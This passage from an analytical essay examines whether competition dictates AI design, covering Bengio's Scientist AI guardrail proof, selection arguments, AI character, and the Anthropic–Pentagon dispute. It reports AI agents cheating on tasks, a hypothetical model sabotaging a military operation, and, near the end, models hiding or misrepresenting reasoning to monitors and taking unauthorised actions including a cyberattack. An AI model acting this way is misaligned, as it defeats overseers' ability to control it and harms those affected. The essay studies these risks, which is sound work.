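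The predictor would learn only from how well it explains data that people have already collected, so its training would not depend on what happens after someone acts on its answers. Bengio compares it to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether or not people respond foolishly to it. Earlier researchers had also considered AI that only makes predictions, but they expected to reward it for predicting the future well. Such a system could increase its reward by making the world easier to predict, for example by misleading people into giving it more computing power. A system that learns only from past data can't improve its score that way.

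Bengio and his colleagues call this property consequence invariance. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to win an election, and a trusted forecast could swing the result. If training favoured predictors whose forecasts helped one candidate, swapping the candidates would change which predictors it favoured. Under consequence-invariant training, the swap makes no difference. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecast, because the question can include the condition that the forecast has been published. If publishing either of two forecasts would make that forecast come true, separate code that people can inspect chooses between them.

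An online critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design partly addresses this objection, since its predictor models the effects of its published answers. The critique also predicts that Scientist AI will have the same kind of alignment failures as agents. This concern applies most strongly to the versions that act.

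### What the proof requires

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even through a safety filter, would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a chosen limit. They prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the highest share of dangerous predictors, at any level of training error, among randomly generated predictors with about that error. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies the share of dangerous predictors. If R is one in a million and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 0.1%. If C is instead a million, the bound is 100% and offers no protection.

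The proof is only a few lines long, and its value depends on C and R being small. The paper gives these conditions as grounds for expecting that:

- Training aims only at the Bayesian posterior, which alone gets a perfect score.
- Nothing in training, including the choice of which version to keep, depends on the consequences of using the answers.
- The predictor learns from labelled data and doesn't start from an existing language model.
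- Nobody has picked the data or the starting assumptions to steer the outcome.
- The harm in question takes many coordinated errors, so chance alone would almost never produce it.

One of the paper's examples is a mental-health chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and real errors might not be independent. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be about 1%.

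Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantee protects people from anything that a randomly initialised network couldn't do, and such a network can do very little. But R compares predictors with similar error. Late in training, that means comparing the trained predictor with the very few random networks that predict equally well, and those might be very capable. Generating networks at random wouldn't reveal how many of these are dangerous, because almost none would be accurate enough to include in the comparison. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. They propose searching for dangerous predictors at each level of error, which could disprove a claim that R is small but couldn't prove it.

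*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of Bengio and collaborators' harm bound, asks whether people can enforce the condition that such a guarantee depends on without assuming the safety it is supposed to establish. The same question applies to C. An engineer can check that the training code contains no reward for consequences, but it is much harder to check that training hasn't favoured dangerous predictors by accident, and anyone who could check that would have little need for the proof.

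The proof also covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or dangers that the training data don't reveal.

### From adviser to guardrail to agent

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that set out the design, argued that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act. Bengio and his co-authors intended Scientist AI to have no goals and very limited means. By April 2026, Bengio accepted that the world was demanding agents, and he saw two ways his design could help.

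His short-term answer is to use the predictor as a guardrail on other companies' agents. In an example from *AI Safety* that closely resembles the payment repairs, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor would estimate the chance of harm with and without the patch, and separate code would block the patch if the difference were too large. The 2026 paper measures the difference in log-odds, which are ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p. The guardrail blocks any action that raises the log-odds of harm by a set amount, α, or more.

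If α is 1, the guardrail blocks anything that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more. If the chance of an outage is 1% without a patch, the guardrail would allow a patch that raised it to 2% and block one that raised it to 3%. But ten patches that each doubled the odds of the same outage would all pass, and together they would raise its chance from 1% to about 91%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of a whole series of releases as a separate condition. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, but withholding a patch may not be cautious when a payment system is already failing.

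Companies already use AI to monitor their agents. Bengio thinks a clever agent could deceive a small monitor, while a large monitor might be as dishonest as the agent because both are trained in similar ways. A predictor trained differently would be less likely to share an agent's hidden goals. He also expects companies to adopt an add-on more readily than a system that would change how they build everything else.

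In the longer term, he proposes turning the predictor into an agent. Software would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose an action based on those estimates. For the payment system, the agent could compare several repairs and install the one most likely to restore payments without exposing customers' data.

The proof does not cover agents built on the predictor. The 2026 paper leaves their safety to future work, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as a current research direction. Bengio said in April that he could use the same kind of mathematics for them.

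An agent creates a new problem even if the predictor is honest, because a search for the best-rated action will also find actions that the predictor has rated too highly. Suppose the predictor mistakenly approves one dangerous plan in 10,000. A person who asks about a single dangerous plan will almost certainly get a warning. Software that searches 20,000 dangerous plans has about an 86% chance of finding at least one that the predictor approves. The proof does not cover honest mistakes like this.

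Bengio proposes to prevent this by training one network both to choose actions and to estimate harm. Developers could then stop the search from exploiting areas where the harm estimates are uncertain. This should help when the system detects its own uncertainty, but the search could still exploit a harm estimate that is wrong but has high confidence.

Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition of harm able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They say theirs needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis. But an agent that searched for the best way to satisfy both a user and a safety goal would subject the definition to that optimisation. For now, the 2026 proof mainly supports the version that buyers want least.

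### How it would compare with ordinary AI

Bengio expects Scientist AI to perform better than an ordinary model trained with the same data and computing power. Its reasoning would have to consist of statements whose truth it also rates, and he thinks a model that learns causes will cope better with unfamiliar situations. Bengio and colleagues add that the predictor could in principle recover everything an ordinary model learns about how text continues, since the labels only add information, but they haven't tested this.

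Acting may be harder. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin pointed out that earlier models had extensive knowledge but were bad at navigating web pages until developers gave them a lot of extra training. Bengio would train the predictor on records of what happened when other agents acted. In answer to arguments like Gwern's that systems unable to act learn less, he would also have an agent choose the experiments that should most reduce its uncertainty.

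In a comment on a forum post of the interview *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Linch doubted that prediction alone could match training by trial and error. Linch imagined a war in which one army's AI tells soldiers where to aim and the other's shoots by itself. An agent built from the predictor could shoot too, so the example is mainly an objection to the version that only gives advice. Whether that agent would shoot as well as a rival trained by trial and error is an open question.

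Bengio expects a Scientist AI to cost about as much as current AI, because developers could reuse the same kinds of network and most of the same techniques. Adding a guardrail to an agent would cost more because it requires a second model. He agreed with Wiblin that training a guardrail as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing needed, though he thought one specialised in predicting harm could need less. A company would also have to run the guardrail on every action. If that doubled the running cost too, the guarded agent would cost as much to run as an equally capable unguarded agent did about three months earlier, assuming AI gets cheaper at its average rate.

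Funding is a bigger obstacle. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that LawZero had raised more than $35 million by August 2025, and Bengio gave about the same figure the following April. Wiblin wrote in a summary of the interview that a true frontier-scale model would take billions. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing from the chipmaker Nvidia (LawZero, 2026), and in September it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that the money will help pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing in Canada. Even the full amount is less than 0.3% of the $107 billion that Anthropic raised.

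Timing may be the plan's weakest point. In April, Bengio expected the next year or two to involve a lot of engineering. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with open models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain larger existing models with the new objective. Retraining is much cheaper and would produce a more capable system sooner, but the guarantee requires training from scratch, so developers in a hurry would probably get a version that the proof doesn't cover.

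The comparisons may also be hard to interpret. Bengio's team found that most of the open models it tried scored lower on benchmarks after a little further training on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to the benchmarks. The same effect might have exaggerated some of the safety taxes other researchers have measured.

### Why a better design may go untried

Wiblin doubted that Scientist AI would be more capable, because if it were, companies would be investing more in it. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand the idea and that he hadn't yet published the mathematics. From talking to people inside the leading companies, he also thought that fierce competition kept them focused on small changes to their current approach. He thought they could afford to try another approach, but that doing so would divert people, code and above all attention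 from keeping up with rivals.

Companies have been able to read the mathematics since July, so that part of his reply is now weaker. They may also have considered the idea and decided it wouldn't work. But a company could neglect a promising design even if it judged the odds correctly.

Suppose a new design has a 10% chance of working, and a leading company that ignores it has a 50% chance of dominating the market. If the company moves a fifth of its staff to the new design, its chance of dominating rises to 90% if the design works and falls to 40% if it doesn't. That averages 45%, so the company does better by ignoring the design. A company far behind might have a 5% chance of dominating if it ignores the design. If it tries the design, its chance might rise to 50% if the design works and fall to 4% if it doesn't, which averages 8.6%. In this example, the leader should try the design only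 if it thinks the chance of success is above 20%, while the company far behind needs only about 2%.

Wiblin suggested that a lagging company might bet on Scientist AI for this reason. Bengio found the idea plausible, but neither named a company. Such a company may lack the billions a full-scale test would cost. If the test succeeded, richer rivals could copy the design, so each company has some reason to wait for another to test it first.

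This complicates the last step of the argument about competition. A safe design can't outcompete unsafe ones until somebody has built it well enough for buyers to compare them, and competition can discourage the companies best able to build it. Public funding is one way around this, because governments can pay for the work without asking any company to slow down. The money from Canada and Germany does so on a small scale.

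### If the design works

Bengio doesn't think a technical success would be enough. Someone could remove the guardrail or tell an agent to fend for itself, and a small group could use safe AI to take power over everyone else. He now considers extreme concentration of power probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. He therefore also wants international agreements. He argues that a demonstrably safe and capable design would make governments more willing to regulate, because they would worry less about holding back their own companies.

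Michael Dickens, another commenter on *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, thought Scientist AI would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligent AI. Linch hoped that people could ask an honest predictor whether a plan for aligning AI would end in disaster, and drop the plan if the predicted chance was, say, 88.5%. Dickens expected only a few people to do so. He expected many others to ask the predictor how to build a superintelligence, and some people to go ahead with the plan despite the 88.5% chance of disaster so that those others wouldn't build one first.

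His prediction assumes that many developers would ignore the warning or not believe it. If they all believed it, even selfish firms might stop racing at full speed, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An honest predictor could therefore slow a race without any agreement, but only if rival companies and governments trusted its forecasts even when somebody else had built it.

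## How tightly competition decides what AI is like

The fifth step of the argument is that researchers can't decide by decree what AI is like. This assumes that competition is strict enough to decide it for them. But a market can favour one design and still leave a rival design with plenty of customers, or take decades to eliminate it. Competition may also determine some properties of AI almost completely and barely affect others.

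### Large patterns and small details

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than people's choices shape technology. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss one another's theories, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe has defended a version in which competition drives the course of technology. States and companies that reject a useful technology risk losing wealth or wars to those that adopt it, so economic and military rivalry narrows the paths technology can take. Dafoe thinks people who stress human choice can also be right, depending mainly on the scale they look at. Competition explains more about the broad course of technology than about its details.

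Railways show how competition can force countries to adopt a technology without settling its design. By 1900 every major power had built them, and a country without them would have moved goods and soldiers far more slowly than its rivals. But Russia laid its rails about nine centimetres further apart than most of Europe did, and it still does. The quick turn to agents in 2025 looks like the decision to build railways, which competition more or less forced on everyone.

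Details that competition leaves open can still matter a great deal. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, its engineers had to convert captured track to a narrower gauge before German trains could use it. If competition determines that AI will act on its own but not what it will refuse to do, designers may still control something important.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition to shape much more of what AI is like, including its goals and moral limits. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that help it spread at the expense of others, whether or not it has intentions.

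Natural selection doesn't need genes. It needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** each new version resembles earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AI meets all three. Developers offer many different models, build new ones with the data and methods of old ones, and imitate whatever sells. Hendrycks compares this to the history of web browsers. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer because it was slow and unreliable, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

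Hendrycks explains why selection would favour selfishness by imagining companies that give their agents different rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it does better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices. Customers and rivals then copy it. As AI takes over the design of new AI, generations of AI may pass very quickly, and the original designers' intentions may have less and less influence. Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic AI, others will build less altruistic systems that outcompete it.

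His three conditions are easy to meet, and meeting them shows only that some traits will spread. Which traits spread depends on who or what does the selecting. Browsers met the conditions too, and they became faster and more secure. People currently decide which AI systems spread, much as breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and breeders have mostly produced dogs that get on well with people.

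Hendrycks makes the good point in reply that an AI can also spread by only appearing useful. Buyers can't select for honesty if they can't check it. His argument is therefore strongest for hidden traits, and for a future where AI systems choose their own successors. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on.

### How strong the pressure is and how long it lasts

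Suppose a safe design and an unsafe one each start with half the market. Use of the unsafe design multiplies by some factor every month, and the safe design's factor is lower by a fraction d. After t months, the safe design's share of the market is

share = (1 − d)<sup>t</sup> / (1 + (1 − d)<sup>t</sup>).

If d is 2%, the safe design still has about 33% of the market after three years. If d is 20%, it has about 0.03%.

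| Monthly disadvantage | Share after 1 year | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
| 2% | 44% | 33% | 8% |
| 5% | 35% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 6% | 0.03% | practically none |

The design in every row is losing share, but in the first row nobody would notice for decades. A design's use can also grow while its share shrinks. If the whole market grew tenfold in three years, the design with a 2% disadvantage would be used 6.5 times as much at the end as at the start.

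The formula assumes that the disadvantage never changes. If engineers removed a 20% disadvantage after six months, the safe design's share would stop falling at 21%. Leading companies replace their models every few months, so they have many chances to remove or add a disadvantage.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the mathematical basis for applying natural selection outside biology. It is useful here because it separates selection from redesign. If z is the strength of some trait in each design, w is the design's growth factor and w̄ is the average growth factor, then

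change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄.

The first term is selection, which depends on whether designs with more of the trait grow faster. In the second term, Δz is the change in the trait from one version of a design to the next.

Suppose half the AI in use answers honestly 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time, and the more honest half has a 2% monthly disadvantage. Selection alone lowers average honesty by 0.1 percentage points in the first month. If every developer also makes its AI more honest by 0.5 points a month, the average rises by 0.4 points. With a 20% disadvantage, selection alone lowers the average by 1.1 points, so the average falls by 0.6 points even with the developers' improvements.

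Designers can therefore outweigh weak selection by improving each version. But a company that studies its sales figures may make the next version less honest long before it loses many customers, so competition can act through the second term as well as the first.

### The case that designers' choices will wash out

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, ask how much room competition leaves for AI character. Character here means an AI system's stable dispositions in situations that call for ethical judgment. They count the instructions and filters around a model as part of its character, along with its trained parameters.

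They think character matters because AI will increasingly hold positions where people have made momentous decisions. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and didn't report it as an attack. In 1991 the commanders of a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering, and the coup collapsed. An AI in either position might have followed its orders.

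MacAskill and Davidson then set out what they consider the main counterargument. Profit, public approval and military power may leave companies with only a narrow range of characters to choose from, perhaps favouring AI that is as helpful as possible, refuses nothing in some settings and flatters its users. Or companies may let each user choose the AI's character. Human instructions limit the effect of character further. Many tasks have one correct answer, so character hardly affects them, and a user who is determined to seize power will ignore an AI's objections or find a way around them.

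Their example is how a company divides its computing power between making AI safer and making it more capable. An AI adviser with a cautious character might nudge the company towards safety, but people would still make the decision, and market forces and the leaders' priorities would probably influence it far more.

### Room for differences

MacAskill and Davidson reply first that these constraints are loose. Companies with very different cultures succeed side by side, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in character. Users also often don't know exactly what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to decide on a vote might be content with many kinds of answer. MacAskill said in an interview with Wiblin that he expected people to hand over more and more decisions like this to AI whose discretion a handful of companies had shaped.

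This works for people without firm views but does much less to stop a determined user, who can split a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts or retrain an open-weight model.

Tests confirm that models deployed at the same time can differ greatly. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

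| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Competition hasn't forced these models to behave alike. But the table is only weak evidence that companies choose their models' characters. Google's two Gemini models differ by 55 percentage points, while Gemini 4 Neon is within about 7 points of the best model in the table. Age, size and training method may explain more of the variation than companies' values do. Buyers also dislike cheating when they catch it, so competition could have produced the best models' low cheating rates.

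The argument over model welfare is a better example of a deliberate choice. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, Anthropic announced a ban in October 2026 on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, to be applied only in extreme cases. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, argues that AI systems aren't conscious and don't suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

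Two companies in the same market have taken opposite positions, and both cite ethics and safety in defense. MacAskill and Davidson note that if AI systems say they are conscious and deserve rights, users may become more willing to grant those rights, so the choice could have lasting effects. But few customers seem likely to switch companies over it, which may be why the companies are free to disagree.

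These differences need not last. Selection can't start without variation, which is the first of Lewontin's conditions. An observer also can't tell from a single snapshot how strong selection is. A design with a 20% monthly disadvantage holds 34% of the market after three months, while one with a 2% monthly disadvantage holds 33% after three years. Someone who saw only those shares would think the two designs were doing equally well, but the first would almost vanish within a few years. Repeated tests could show whether models that cheat lose customers, and whether their successors come to behave like the market leaders.

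MacAskill and Davidson also suggest that AI may advance too fast for markets to eliminate choices that put a developer at only a slight disadvantage. This follows from the formula if a month of competition always has the same effect. Hendrycks would object that selection depends on the number of generations, and faster progress means more generations a year. Companies also compare many versions of a model during training and discard most of them before release, and that kind of selection could speed up as AI progress does.

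### Traits that buyers test rarely or constantly

Designers should have the most freedom over behaviour that barely affects sales. MacAskill and Davidson's main example is how AI behaves in a constitutional crisis in which a head of state gives an order that may be illegal, the branches of government disagree about it, and AI systems run much of the army's logistics and the police's communications. Customers hardly ever choose an AI for how it would behave in such a crisis, because these crises are so rare, but the AI's behaviour could decide the outcome.

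In one version of their scenario, the company wrote the AI's principles alone and never tested them in a similar crisis. Nobody knows what the AI will do, and rival factions compete for power in the confusion. In the other version, constitutional scholars, military leaders and both main political parties helped write the principles, and developers tested them in thousands of simulated crises, so everyone knows in advance how the AI will respond. The second approach would take some staff time and computing, which a large company could easily spare.

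This is a persuasive case for precautions that take few resources, but the lack of a market test is also a weakness. Customers would quickly notice if an AI was bad at accounting, but a flaw in how it would act during a coup might go unnoticed until one happened. The market could also shape that conduct indirectly, just as breeders who select animals for one trait often change others by accident. If companies reward AI for obedience in millions of ordinary tasks, it may also be more obedient in a crisis, even though nobody selected for that.

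Flattery is much harder for designers to control, since users react to it every day. A model that praises a poor business plan pleases its user at once, and any losses come months later. If flattery brought a model only a few percent more growth each month, a franker rival would lose most of its market share within a few years. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users. Users' complaints about the update show that people will accept only so much flattery. Competition may therefore favour flattery that is too subtle to notice, which developers would also find harder to measure and remove.

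Competitive pressure varies by type of customer. A programmer whose AI praises faulty code finds out when the program fails, but someone who wants reassurance after an argument with a friend may never find out that the AI's advice was bad. A developer that sells mainly to businesses could therefore have more commercial reason to build a frank AI than one that sells mainly companionship.

### Expectations that last

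Path dependence means that early choices affect which later choices are easy, expected or possible. MacAskill and Davidson think it could give today's designers a lasting influence, because the public doesn't yet have firm expectations of AI. People who get used to AI with ethical commitments might be horrified by a model that helps with something cruel, while those used to AI as a pure instrument might resent any model that objects to a legal request. Companies would then build what their customers had come to expect.

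Path dependence can decide between AI designs that sell about equally well, but a large enough commercial gain will overcome it. Suppose a company loses 10 of every 100 customers if its AI behaves in a way they don't expect. It would lose those 10 by removing ethical objections that customers expect, or by adding objections when customers expect obedience. Either design can therefore last, and the one that came first has the advantage. But if removing the objections also brought in 15 new customers, companies would remove them whatever customers had expected.

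The shift to agents fits the second case, because the habits people had formed with chatbots didn't prevent it. MacAskill and Davidson cite large changes in public attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition to show that opinion is malleable. But if opinion changes that easily, a scandal or sales campaign could also undo an expectation that designers create today.

Path dependence also arises inside companies. Staff may resist changing a character they worked hard to create, developers reuse old training data, and one generation of AI helps to build the next. All three could preserve a trait even without public support, whether the trait is good or bad.

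### Whether developers get the character they aim for

All four of MacAskill and Davidson's replies assume that developers can give an AI roughly the character they intend. Several readers disputed this when the essay appeared online. One thought that training might not produce the intended values in unfamiliar situations, and complained that the essay barely considered what would happen if it didn't. One of the two writers agreed that work on AI character is valuable only if there is some predictable link between the character a developer aims for and the one it gets. He thought such a link was likely enough to make the work worthwhile, and estimated the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 10%.

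Others found the idea of character too broad, since it seemed to cover everything that people usually call an AI's goals or values. Defined that broadly, character matters almost by definition. The breadth also confuses the debate about competition, because evidence that a company is free to choose its AI's tone of voice can seem to show that it is free to choose the AI's goals.

Some companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The most forceful objection was that the tasks developers reward in training influence a model much more than these documents do, and that developers choose those tasks to make the model competitive. The critic who raised it asked for an example of such a document leading a company to aim for something significantly different from the most competitive AI, and suspected that there were almost none. In terms of the Price equation, he was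 saying that competition controls the second term as well as the first.

Another reader replied that developers probably use these documents to set some of the rewards, and that a character formed early might survive later training. That training might even reinforce it, because a model learns partly from its own output. Outsiders know too little about how companies train their models to settle this.

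Critics also doubted that today's choices would affect superintelligent AI. MacAskill and Davidson largely agree. They expect most of the benefit to come earlier, while AI is influential but not yet overwhelmingly capable. AI's character in those years could affect who holds power when superintelligence arrives and how well people understand the danger.

### When the buyer is the Pentagon

Governments will also make demands. For instance, MacAskill and Davidson expect that no government will tolerate AI that might try to overthrow it. They worry that such demands will arrive haphazardly and push some companies aside unnecessarily. Their fourth reply is that developers should smooth the transition by agreeing in advance with the people who hold power on limits to AI's behaviour, and by making it possible to verify that the AI stays within those limits. They call this compromise alignment.

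In one of their scenarios of what could happen otherwise, a model of exemplary character sabotages a military operation it considers unjust. The president accuses its maker of building a dangerous ideological weapon, and the armed forces switch to a competitor's model that simply follows instructions.

A real dispute had already gone partly this way, without any sabotage. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its main dates from a later court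 opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and on 24 February gave Anthropic three days to accept.

The company's head, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February, saying he "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon's spokesman had said that no company would dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a part in those decisions and objected only to the two uses.

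The government did much more than end a contract. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

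Hegseth had made the two designations under different laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions about them. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Her ruling left the military free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly during an operation.

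By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and moved its Maven intelligence system to other models, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Sankar, the technology chief of the military software company Palantir, said the replacement had no operational impact. Palantir sells to the Pentagon, so he had reason to be reassuring. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the court probably would.

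Anthropic's share within the Pentagon fell to zero in about seven months. A single customer that can exclude a supplier can act much faster than thousands of customers leaving one by one. The military also has other models to choose from. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes early deployments of leading models adapted for military use.

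Anthropic fared much better in the rest of the market. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still earned more than OpenAI in the third quarter and had the top-ranked public model in November. Refusing may have won it some customers, though nobody has measured how many. The refusal is a partial answer to the critic who asked when a company had ever aimed for something other than the most competitive AI. It is only partial because the dispute was about contract terms, and a company can prohibit a use in its contracts without changing how its model behaves.

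The dispute is less encouraging for compromise alignment. Anthropic and the Pentagon negotiated for months and failed to agree because they wanted incompatible things. Advance talks can prevent misunderstandings, but a buyer has little reason to accept a developer's limits when other developers will supply AI without those limits.

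## What researchers can decide without their rivals' consent

Anthropic's management, not its researchers, refused the Pentagon's terms. Researchers who want a safer design have to persuade their own employer before rivals become the obstacle, though the argument about competition often treats a company and its researchers as one. On their own or in groups, researchers can invent cheaper safe methods, write the documents that set a model's behaviour, publish results or withhold them, warn the public, refuse work, or leave. Most of these actions affect, at most, what their own company builds, but a few can change what kind of AI the world uses.

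### Writing the rules for a model

Fairly few people write the documents that describe the character leading companies want their models to have. Anthropic trains its models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Three others made major contributions, including Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2012. The acknowledgements name about 60 people, 17 of them from outside the company, and credit several Claude models with some first-draft text.

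OpenAI involves more people in this work. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes to its equivalent document, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from many departments approve the final version.

The people who write a company's guidelines for AI behaviour have a real say in what it builds, but commercial pressure limits their influence. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic's more detailed guidelines may be shaped by what is commercially viable, and that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI more cautiously. OpenAI usually aims for behaviour no more than three months ahead of its current models, so its writers mostly describe what the company already does or firmly plans to do. Both companies admit that training doesn't always produce the behaviour they describe.

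Anyone may copy either document for free, so the writers could in principle influence AI at other companies too. But a rival that copied the text would still have to train a model to follow it and accept any resulting loss of sales.

### Refusing and leaving

In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Pentagon then broke with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. The letter didn't stop the sale, though it may have influenced the terms. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

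Refusing to do the work puts more pressure on an employer than signing a letter does. If one researcher refuses a task, a colleague can usually take it over. A large group with rare skills could delay a project, though its bargaining power will shrink as AI does more of the research. Even a successful refusal changes only what one company builds, and its rivals may gain from the delay.

Researchers who leave can speak more freely, but they lose their influence inside the company. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A warning like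 this can affect every developer in a country if it leads to a law, but voters and politicians decide whether that happens.

The departures with the largest effect so far came in 2021, when a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic. The founders gained control over one company's designs, and five years later it had the top-ranked public model. They also added a competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, extra competitors usually increase the danger. Askell and colleagues describe Anthropic's strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers among the leaders. The bet succeeds only if Anthropic's example and research improve its rivals' safety more than competition from Anthropic reduces it by making them hurry.

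### What employees feared in November 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. In internal tests, these models were difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

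Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It said it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security.

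Anthropic's objection to internal-only use is strong. Models that the two companies were still testing had already taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. An unreleased model can also help build its successor. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, but was using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation.

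Mills's report shows that staff can start a serious debate and get their employers to respond in public, but it gives little evidence that they can decide the outcome. The sources are anonymous, nobody knows what share of employees agree with them, and neither company promised to stop training. An earlier case suggests that caution usually affects only the date and terms of a release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra broadly and initially limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It isn't clear how much pressure from staff contributed to these changes.

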